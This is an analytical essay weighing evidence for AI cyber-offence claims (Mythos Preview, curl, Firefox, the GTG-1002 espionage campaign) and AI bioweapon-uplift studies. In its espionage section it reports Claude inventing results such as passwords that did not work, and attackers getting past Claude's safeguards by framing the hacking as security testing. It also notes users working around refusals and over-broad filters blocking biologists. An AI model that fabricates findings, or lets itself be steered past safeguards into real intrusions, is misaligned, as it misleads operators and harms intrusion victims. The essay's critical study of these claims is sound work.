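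At first the experiment also lacked a control. A reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on the flawed and repaired versions. All six flagged the flawed code every time, but three also flagged the repaired code every time, so their answers did not distinguish flawed code from repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in every run.

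Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a harder test. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability, without saying what kind it was. Each model had eight runs per file. The five included Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4, both far stronger than the small models in Fort's test. No model gave a fully correct account of either flaw in any run.

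Some runs did partly succeed. On the FreeBSD file, GPT 5.4 named the right function and part of the mechanism in two of eight runs. Opus 4.6 reached the function in seven, but only after reporting something else. On the OpenBSD file, the open-weight model Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned the right function in all eight runs, but only once as its main finding. When Semgrep supplied just the relevant function, Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 identified the FreeBSD flaw every time, though neither met the strictest scoring standard, which required the exact size of the overflow. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 gave a complete account in one of eight runs.

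A search for flaws doesn't need a high success rate per run. If GPT 5.4's true rate on the FreeBSD file is two in eight, ten runs have a 94% chance of pointing to the right function at least once, although somebody must then sort the correct answer from the wrong ones. Semgrep had no results for Mythos Preview on the same files with the same prompts. Anthropic's OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs spread over many files, and Carlini and colleagues did not say how many looked at the file with the flaw, so Mythos Preview might also have failed eight times in a row.

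AISLE soon answered the complaint that it had pointed the models at the flaw. In *System Over Model*, Fort described a simple scanner that sends every file in a project to a cheap model, prompts it about common memory errors, and has it review its own findings. He ran six models three times each on the complete FreeBSD file. Every model found the flaw at least once, and five of the six never reported it in the repaired version. He did not report finding the OpenBSD flaw this way.

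The scanner then checked about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel and flagged hundreds of possible flaws. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 it ranked highest and found several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. All his experiments that weekend cost under $100. He did not test whether the famous FreeBSD flaw would have ranked high enough for anyone to review. A researcher writing as clearbluejar ran the scanner over a whole subsystem with two models, and it appeared to miss the flaw with both, though the researcher later revised the explanation for this.

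Others also credited the software around the model. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a guest article on the Asia-Pacific internet registry's blog, reports that its author replicated the frontier findings with commercial models and an open-source framework. Such results make it hard to argue that only a restricted model can find old, overlooked flaws. They don't show whether Mythos Preview is better at finding them, because nobody compared the models using the same software and budget.

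### What happened at curl and Firefox

The most quoted evidence against Anthropic came from curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that he signed up for access, never received it, and then accepted someone else's offer to run the scan. The scan report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, of low severity, judged three to be false positives, and called the fifth "just a bug". The report also described about twenty other bugs, nearly all real. Some later accounts give other numbers. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counts four false positives, apparently including the ordinary bug.

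Stenberg concluded that the excitement was "primarily marketing". He saw no sign that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than earlier AI tools, which had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. He also noted that those tools had already found the easy bugs, and that curl was only one project.

Defenders of the model said that curl had been checked so carefully that there was little left to find. But the next release of curl, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity, according to SecurityWeek. AISLE (2026) had found six of the 18, all after the Mythos scan. One, which had been in the code since 2001, made curl reuse a connection after the user had changed security credentials. The Mythos report had listed connection reuse among the areas it covered. So there were more vulnerabilities to find, and the scan missed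 them. However, Stenberg's article had prompted many researchers to examine curl, and AISLE did not say how much computing it used.

A second round in August was a better comparison, because the result to beat was public beforehand. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security listed no findings. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) recounts how AISLE then ran its own system and submitted 29 reports. Within days, curl's security team accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. This is stronger evidence than AISLE's tests on the showcase flaws, because curl's security team, not AISLE, decided which findings counted. It shows that AISLE's complete product found vulnerabilities that two other complete products had missed. How much effort went into each search is unknown, as is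 whether AISLE's system would have done even better with Mythos Preview inside it.

In November an Anthropic scanning service reported 45 more vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg's team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg praised the quality of the reports but said the service classed bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. He acknowledged that his team had raised its own standard during the year, and Anthropic does not seem to state which model the service uses. Even so, the result does not fit well with the 89% agreement on severity that Anthropic got from its contractors.

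The main evidence on the other side came from Firefox. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Mythos Preview found 271 of them. A browser is a much larger target than curl, with many more ways in, and other AI tools had searched Firefox less thoroughly. But Opus 4.6 had earlier found 112 bugs in Firefox, all of them real. The rise from 112 to 271 could reflect a better model, a longer search or both.

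### Why GPT-5.5 looked like an equal

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already on general sale, and sceptics argued that it matched Mythos Preview without causing any disaster. Some of AISI's results supported them. In AISI's first tests, Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles and completed the practice network The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, according to a summary in AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reported that Mythos Preview scored about the same as several older models on easier puzzles. GPT-5.5 later completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts as well.

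AISI had tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. When AISI published new results, The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* explained that Anthropic had given its partners a stronger version. People who said the two models were equally capable were often right about the version they had seen.

| Test | Mythos Preview, early | Mythos Preview, partners' version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
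| The Last Ones, completed attempts | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, completed attempts | none | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ExploitBench, flaws turned into full control | not reported | 16 to 18 of 41 | 1 to 2 of 41 |

Ten attempts per model are too few to show reliably which is better. If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good at The Last Ones and succeeded nine times in twenty attempts between them, Mythos Preview would still get six or more of those successes about 18% of the time. Three successes to none on Cooling Tower, AISI's other practice network, would happen by chance about 11% of the time. Both networks also lack active defenders, and the model starts with access to them. They test a different skill from finding unknown flaws in software.

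ExploitBench tests something closer to what Anthropic claimed. It gives models descriptions of 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, leaves the standard defences on, and scores how far each attack gets. Mythos Preview's lead on this test is far too large to be luck. XBOW, a security company with access to Mythos Preview, also found it much better than GPT-5.5 at spotting flaws in websites when both models had only the source code. This is some of the best evidence that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws, but the test was private. Mythos Preview was also much more expensive to run, and XBOW thought GPT-5.5 was the better choice for most purposes.

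Saturated benchmarks added to the confusion. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to the highest achievable mark, so a stronger model cannot score much higher. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 known flaws, GPT-5.5 and the partners' version of Mythos Preview scored almost the same. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's tasks have descriptions too vague for any model to solve them, and suspects that the highest achievable score is below the roughly 95% this implies.

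### How far ahead the model was

In June 2026 Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, the Cyber-ECI, and fitted a straight line to the best scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview reached its score about seven months earlier than the line predicted (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months early (1 to 5 months).

Most of the benchmarks test exploitation, so Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in that skill. There is good evidence that it beat the trend. Its lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain from the index alone, because the two models' intervals overlap slightly, but the ExploitBench results support it. Anthropic created one of the tests behind the jump, a set of 405 financial programs that thieves had attacked, and the other tests came from outside the company.

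To assess how well Mythos Preview finds flaws, Epoch AI looked at public records of vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations. The number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This may reflect a better model, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free usage and OpenAI was funding its own programme, and searching harder finds more flaws even with an old model. Epoch AI therefore left open how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It thought the advantage lay more in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity, which save reviewers' time. The November results from curl cast some doubt on the better judgement of severity, if the scanning service runs a similar model.

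Results from the next model in the family gave no reason to revise the estimate for exploitation. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June and described it as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at exploitation. On CyScenarioBench, which the security firm Irregular built to test complete attacks, Mythos 5 finished 36.7% of its runs, Mythos Preview 29.2%, and Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model outside the Mythos family, 16.6%. The Mythos family's advantage had lasted into a second model and appeared on a test that Anthropic did not build. There was still no comparable public test of finding flaws.

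### What each side stood to gain

Anthropic's warning also served as advertising, and much of the favourable evidence came from usage that the company provided for free. *The 'Mythos Moment'*, by profserious, lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Some sell security products, and Google develops competing models. The partners had reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic because it was giving them early access, but their detailed findings are still useful. Stenberg was scathing even though curl also got its scan for free.

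AISLE's argument that the system around a model matters more than the model is also its sales pitch. Fort was open about his position. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, a reply to critics, he narrowed his claim to finding flaws, where he said AISLE matched Mythos, and made no claim about writing exploits. His evidence was public credit for confirmed vulnerabilities. AISLE and Anthropic each had credit for three in FreeBSD. In an April release of the encryption library OpenSSL, AISLE had credit for five and Anthropic for one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. The credits are real, but counting them favours whichever company has finished the disclosure process, and Anthropic had thousands of findings still waiting. Fort acknowledged that either company might have unpublished ones. He was also writing after a US government order had suspended access to Mythos for non-US nationals,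 and he offered AISLE as a European alternative.

The security expert Bruce Schneier dismissed the Mythos launch as marketing and cited research by AISLE, a company he reportedly advises. Fort's reply quotes Schneier's praise for AISLE but does not mention any advisory role. If the report is correct, Schneier's opinion is not independent support for AISLE's view.

Semgrep's results also suited its business. It found that models did better when conventional software first narrowed the search, which is close to what Semgrep sells, and it called this finding "not unwelcome". OpenAI gained from any comparison that put GPT-5.5 level with Mythos Preview, since customers could buy GPT-5.5 immediately. But OpenAI was also selling AI security tools, so it had no interest in persuading people that such tools were overrated.

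### A test that could have settled it sooner

The dispute over exploitation was the easier one to settle, because testers can use flaws that maintainers have already fixed and publish the details without endangering anyone. They give each model the same flaws and count the working attacks it produces. Anthropic ran this comparison privately with Firefox flaws before the launch. If it had let an outside group do the same with the partners' version, much of the argument about GPT-5.5 would have been unnecessary.

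Settling the dispute over finding flaws required a test that changed only the model. Anthropic could have done this before the announcement by running Opus 4.6 on the same OpenBSD code with the same scaffold. The thousand runs with Mythos Preview cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the famous OpenBSD flaw. Outsiders could have run the test too, because Opus 4.6 was on public sale, had finished training before the flaw became known, and could be given the old code, but Semgrep stopped at eight runs per file.

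Such a test should count all the confirmed flaws, because success or failure on the OpenBSD flaw alone would prove little. A model that finds a particular flaw in 0.1% of runs will miss it in 37% of thousand-run searches (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). Testers should compare the models at an equal number of runs and again at equal cost, because Mythos Preview could find more flaws per run than another model but fewer per dollar. An attacker with a limited budget cares about the number found per dollar.

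To test AISLE's claim about systems, testers would also need to run Mythos Preview and a cheap model in both Anthropic's scaffold and AISLE's system, giving all four combinations the same code and budget. If Mythos Preview found more flaws in both systems, the advantage would come from the model. Fort would be right that the system matters most if AISLE's system found more with either model. Some of the code should already be patched, to identify models that report flaws in everything. The maintainers should judge the reports without knowing which combination produced them, and each company should publish a hash of its full set of reports before the judging starts. AISI already had access to Mythos Preview and sells no scanner, so it could have kept the details of unpatched flaws private and published only the totals.

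## Anthropic's report of an AI-run espionage campaign

In November 2025, five months before the claims about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced that spies had used Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Outsiders could not test this claim, because the main evidence was the record of what the spies had asked Claude to do, and only Anthropic had it. People who doubted the claims about Mythos Preview could at least try other models on the same code.

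### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September. A group Anthropic named GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run without substantial human intervention.

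The report also said that most of the attempted break-ins failed. Anthropic confirmed that a handful succeeded and, according to The Verge, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the hackers had stolen data from four victims. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. People chose the targets and approved each important step. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, told a congressional hearing in December that the attackers had used no fundamentally new techniques (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

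### What investigators normally publish

A security company's report on a hacking campaign usually includes indicators of compromise, which are traces the attack left behind, such as the internet addresses of the attackers' servers, the domain names they registered, and hashes that identify their files. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) explains that other organisations can search their own records for these traces and infer whether the same campaign hit them.

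This also lets outsiders check the report. A company that finds one of the addresses in its logs from the right week has evidence of the attack that doesn't depend on the original investigator's word. Firms that track hacking groups can compare the servers and files with those from earlier attacks and reach their own conclusions about who was responsible.

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise and did not name the hacking tools involved. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained nothing defenders could act on, and that existing defences already detected the techniques it described. A specialist writing as djnn, quoted in The Stack, said that the report "smells like bullshit" and that hardly any of it was verifiable.

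In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to release them to the public.

There are good reasons to keep some evidence private. Victims may not want their customers to know about a break-in, and the logs may contain stolen data. Publicity can damage an ongoing investigation, and an account of how Anthropic caught this group would help other groups avoid detection. These reasons justify withholding the victims' names and the raw logs, but they apply less to the addresses of the attackers' servers, because Anthropic had already banned the group's accounts and announced the discovery. Such indicators may have been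 of little use, since the group hid the origin of its traffic and relied mostly on common open-source tools, but Anthropic could have explained this.

Even good indicators would not have settled whether AI ran the attack, because a victim can see a login attempt but usually can't tell whether a person or a model made it. The security firm Volexity had this problem in October 2025, when it published indicators for a group that it believed was using language models. According to The Stack, Volexity was highly confident but warned that no single piece of evidence could prove it. Its evidence of AI use was indirect, based on the pace and variety of the attacks and on some nonsensical decisions. Anthropic, by contrast, had direct evidence of AI use but no public evidence of the attack.

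### Whether the attack happened

Few critics said outright that Anthropic had invented the campaign, although heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the security researcher Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt". But no victim appears to have come forward, and the official documents that mention the attack rely on Anthropic's report. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) cited it when asking Anthropic to testify. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, cites it as the only source for every technique in its entry on the campaign. When a congressman asked Graham what the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its parent department could see of such incidents, Graham said he was not familiar with the specifics.

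Some people enlarged the claim when they repeated it. Graham said in written testimony that the targets were foreign governments and global companies. At the same hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner called the campaign an attack "against our country". Rob Lee, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, wrote that there were about 30 US targets. A reader of all these accounts might think that several sources had confirmed the attack, when there was only one.

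Even so, Anthropic probably did not make the attack up. The company said it had notified victims, the authorities and other AI developers, any of whom could have contradicted it, and Graham testified under oath. The story also embarrassed Anthropic, because the hackers had tricked Claude by presenting the attack as legitimate security testing, and the company took up to two weeks to notice.

Exaggeration is harder to rule out. Each victim knows only what happened on its own network, and outsiders could not check Anthropic's figures against the logs. Anthropic first wrote in its public summary that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second". A day later it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, which is perhaps a thousand times slower.

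Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate. After Senator Chris Murphy responded to the report by calling for regulation, LeCun told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open models "regulated out of existence". Anthropic did have a political interest in the story, and Graham used his testimony to argue for more government testing and for keeping advanced chips from China. Meta, which had released open models, had an opposing interest. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that Anthropic's figures were wrong.

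### Who was behind it

Klein and Graham gave several reasons for blaming the Chinese state. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators worked from about nine to six, took lunch breaks, had weekends off and stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he could not disclose.

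The working hours suggest that the operators had office jobs in China, but not that the state employed them, and a careful impostor could keep the same hours. The overlap in infrastructure is better evidence, but other firms would have needed the indicators to check it. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

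Several experts wondered why Chinese spies would use an American model whose owner could watch them. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. Graham's simpler explanation was that American models were the best available. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) later described another group of Chinese-speaking hackers, including two undergraduates, who used Claude. If the report is accurate, hackers in China do choose Claude. The report also attributed the 2025 campaign to a "suspected" state-sponsored group, a weaker claim than Anthropic had originally made.

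How much uplift Claude gave the group also depends on who its members were, since an expert state team might have managed the same break-ins without Claude.

### How much of the work Claude did unaided

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not believe that attackers could get so much more out of the models than other people could. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes him asking why the models gave the hackers what they wanted "90% of the time". But Anthropic's figure was the share of the work the model did, not its success rate, so it could be high even if the operation mostly failed.

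Tentler's reading is understandable, because Anthropic never said what it was counting. The full report gives 80 to 90% of "tactical work", and the public summary gives 80 to 90% of "the campaign". In his testimony Graham applied the same range to "campaign tasks" and to work that had previously required humans. These are different quantities. Anthropic's own documents contain enough detail to calculate Claude's share in several ways:

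| What is counted | Claude's share |
|---|---|
| Working time, in two examples from the report | 95 to 97% |
| Separate steps, in the same two examples | 82% and 88% |
| Workers, if Claude replaced ten people and had one supervisor | 91% |
| Approvals at critical decision points | 0% |

In one of the examples, Claude works for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. If Claude works for two hours and the operator for five minutes, Claude accounts for 96% of the working time. The same example lists nine steps for Claude and two for the operator, so Claude accounts for 82% of the steps. Counting steps gives figures within Anthropic's range, but whoever writes the list decides how finely to divide the work. Anthropic could have raised Claude's share by splitting one of Claude's steps into three, without any change in what the model did.

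None of these figures includes the time people spent preparing. Klein said that humans built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the operation. If Claude worked for 100 hours and the operators supervised it for four, Claude's share of the time would be 96%. If the operators had also spent 100 hours building the software, Claude's share would drop to 49%. They could reuse the software against new targets, so Claude's share would rise again as the campaign grew.

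It is also unclear how to count work that neither Claude nor a person did. If Claude starts an ordinary scanning program that runs for an hour, the program does most of the work, as it would have for a human hacker twenty years ago. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but said that readers still did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to intervene, or how reliable the results were. Anthropic based its estimate partly on the speed of the requests. The speed shows that nobody typed each request by hand, but not how much Claude decided and how much the hackers' software decided for it.

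Anthropic could have answered much of this without helping any attacker. It could have published how many actions Claude took between human messages, how often the operators corrected Claude rather than just approving its work, and how often Claude succeeded at each stage. Klein's estimate that the campaign would otherwise have needed about ten people is closer to a measure of uplift, but Anthropic did not explain how it reached that number.

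### What later cases added

Anthropic's September 2026 report contains evidence that other hackers have since worked in a similar way to GTG-1002, but no new evidence about GTG-1002 itself. According to the company, the method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. In one theft of login credentials, which covered more than 40 companies and took about 34 hours, AI agents did "nearly all of the work", though Anthropic again did not define the unit it used to measure work.

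This time the company published indicators of compromise for several of the operations. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reported that security experts largely applauded Anthropic's report, though it gave no figures on the overall scale of misuse. Microsoft had published its own investigation of part of the Russian operation in July, two months before Anthropic's report. Microsoft's investigation is good evidence that the operation took place and that the hackers were linked to Russia, but it does not verify how much Claude did.

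Some other companies' reports are closer to Anthropic's claim than others. At the December 2025 hearing, Royal Hansen of Google described malicious programs that get new code from a language model while they are running. A model that supplies code to a program is not running a campaign, though. Better evidence for Anthropic's claim comes from government tests in which models have completed practice networks, and from OpenAI's disclosure that its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. That was a real intrusion with a named victim, and no human hacker was directing it.

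By late 2026, there was little reason to doubt that AI models could carry out most of an intrusion, and Tentler's objection no longer held in its general form. But these results came from newer models, so they make Anthropic's account of 2025 more believable without showing that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work that September.

### What a confidential review could establish

Anthropic could have let a trusted outsider read the logs in private and publish a verdict. It has accepted similar reviews of other claims. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed part of an Anthropic risk report using a confidential supplement, which included an internal review and some results of the company's internal monitoring. METR listed the public and non-public evidence separately, so readers could see what kinds of material it had relied on.

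A reviewer with the GTG-1002 logs could have confirmed that the conversations took place, counted the human interventions, and recalculated Claude's share of the work by time, steps and decisions. This would have largely settled what the 80 to 90% figure meant. The reviewer could also have checked how often Claude failed and whether the examples in the report were typical or unusually impressive.

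The reviewer could not have confirmed from the logs alone that the break-ins succeeded, because Claude sometimes claimed successes that had not happened. The reviewer would also have needed records from at least a few victims, with times that matched Claude's activity. The logs would not have shown what the hackers did outside Claude, so if they spent days working by hand or with another model, Anthropic's estimate of human effort would be too low. To confirm the link to the Chinese state, the reviewer would have needed other intelligence about the hackers, which a government agency is more likely to have than an organization like METR.

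A reviewer also has to know that the logs are complete. If Anthropic had published a hash of the full set in November 2025, as it later did for individual Mythos Preview findings, it could not have changed the logs afterward without detection, but it could still have left out some accounts at the start. The reviewer would therefore need to search the company's systems rather than accept logs the company selected. After a pilot review of several companies, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public. For an incident like this one, the reviewer's public statement should at least give the unit behind each percentage, the records the reviewer saw, and any claim the reviewer could not confirm. The reviewer would also have to be independent of the company.

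Such demands could discourage companies from reporting misuse. David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, warned after the September 2026 report that companies would stop sharing these cases if nobody rewarded or required it. A private review of a few central figures would burden a company much less than publishing its logs. Other organisations would still need the indicators to find out whether the same hackers had attacked them.

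## Whether language models help novices make biological weapons

Outsiders have a better chance of testing the claim that language models help untrained people make biological weapons than they had of checking Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign. They could not rerun the campaign, but they can recruit volunteers, give half of them a model and compare the results. Several groups have done this since January 2024. Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so the volunteers have written plans, answered exam questions or worked with a harmless virus. People who accept the results still disagree about what they imply for a real attack.

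### OpenAI's 2024 study and the quarrel over its statistics

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half of each group could also use GPT-4, a large language model (LLM). Participants had up to five hours to complete five written tasks covering the stages of an attack, from the first idea to the release. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks, and its experts marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

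On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it. For students, the difference was 0.25 points. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that none of the differences was statistically significant. By convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

OpenAI had applied a stricter standard than 5%, because it had compared the groups on many measures. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely it is that one will look significant by luck. Suppose that GPT-4 made no difference, and that OpenAI looked only at accuracy, on five tasks for experts and five for students. If the ten comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

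1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

The Bonferroni correction, which OpenAI used, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, each result has to meet a 0.5% threshold, and the chance of any false alarm falls back to about 5% (1 − 0.995^10 ≈ 4.9%). But researchers then miss more real effects. A test with a 50% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% threshold has only about an 18% chance at 0.5%.

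In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the correction for multiple comparisons was a mistake and made the risk look smaller than it was. He thought it suited a search through many possible effects with no particular hypothesis, whereas OpenAI's one obvious question from the start was whether access to a model makes people more accurate.

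Marcus was right that a single planned test needs no correction for multiple comparisons. But researchers who pick their main measure after seeing the results can pick whichever one came out significant, and the correction exists to prevent that. OpenAI could have avoided the argument by publicly naming total accuracy as its main measure before the experiment. Marcus himself called for a larger study of experts with one test, chosen in advance.

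Some of his other arguments were weaker. He pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen only once in 32 tries if each result were a coin flip. But the same people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to contain a few stronger biologists could have scored higher on all of them. He also noted that on one task four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a worrying score, compared with one of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of those five high scorers would still be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

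OpenAI raised a more basic objection to significance tests, which is that their conventions mainly guard against false alarms, while in this field a missed danger may do far more harm. A statistically significant result also would not have shown that 0.88 points mattered, since OpenAI did not know how much better people's access to information would have to become before it was dangerous. The study also can't show that experts gain more than students, because the experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly, while students with the ordinary version spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

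### RAND's red teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a similar study by RAND, a non-profit research organisation. RAND recruited 15 teams of three people to plan biological attacks. All the teams could use the internet, and some could also use one of two chatbots, which RAND did not name. Outside evaluators scored the plans and found no significant difference between those from teams with a chatbot and those from teams without one. Walsh (2024) reviewed both studies for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

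Fifteen teams are too few to reveal anything but a very large effect. The evaluators also judged that none of the plans was likely to succeed, which makes it hard to tell whether any team got useful help. Walsh suggested comparing the reasons the plans failed, which the scores didn't show.

Partway through, the researchers noticed that some teams were struggling to get past the chatbots' safeguards, so they added a team with long experience of language models. Its average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. RAND inferred that a team's make-up mattered more than access to a model. This is plausible, but the added team was also good at reading scientific papers, and with only one such team, RAND could not tell which advantage raised its score. The ordinary teams' trouble with the safeguards suggests that RAND partly measured the safeguards. A test of planning also could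 not support RAND's broad conclusion that language models did not increase the risk of an attack.

### The positions in 2025

The two studies encouraged the view that models added little. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a December 2024 review, concluded that getting information from the public models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with using the internet. It also stressed that an attacker needs much more than information.

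Brent and McKelvey argued in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025) that such assessments understated the danger. They thought assessors had wrongly assumed that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain through practice and can't easily put into words. As a counterexample, they cited a Norwegian extremist who made explosives for a 2011 attack without formal training. They also listed what an attacker has to get right and judged that three models from 2024 could accurately guide a user through recovering a live, dangerous virus. RAND, which had published the 2024 null result, published an edition of their paper in December 2025.

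Their test of the models is evidence about the quality of the instructions, but it doesn't show what a novice could do with them. The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can learn a dangerous skill, but it can also be read as less alarming, because he learned it without a language model. If written instructions are enough, a model's uplift depends on how much sooner than a web search it finds the right ones, and on how well it corrects people's mistakes.

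Meanwhile, written tests had stopped being reassuring. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's (2026) account of a later trial. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI questioned whether developers' biology tests measured the risk of someone developing a bioweapon at all. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) cites this critique for the point that written questions don't capture the hands-on skill that laboratory work demands. This gap hardly mattered while models failed the questions, but once they did well, it was unclear what their scores implied.

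Anthropic had to decide what to do about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before anyone had settled whether language models help novices make biological weapons. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's own trials with novices showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a bioweapon. They add that earlier uplift studies were extremely small, with 8 to 10 participants, for example. Because Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 was over its threshold for stricter safeguards, it switched them on as a precaution.

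Turning on filters as a precaution mainly burdens legitimate users, because filters that block dangerous questions also block some harmless ones from biologists. But METR points out that good filters take months to build, and that developers who deploy them early can find and reduce unnecessary refusals before the filters are urgently needed.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, ran the largest and longest trial on this question in a physical laboratory. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a set of goals, but no instructions for reaching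 them.

In three of the five tasks, participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble DNA and produce a virus, which are the core steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus, and the tasks together did not form a procedure for making a dangerous one. The model group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

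Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). If models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the model group about 76% of the time (P = 0.759). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the results for each task:

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
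|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks and finished the cell task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Anyone who reaches the last step of a task has passed all the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to show up again at every later step.

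Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between weeks two and eight, those with models became less convinced that the models were helping, and those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. The participants who used models most did no better on the cell task than those who used them least.

### What nine successes can show

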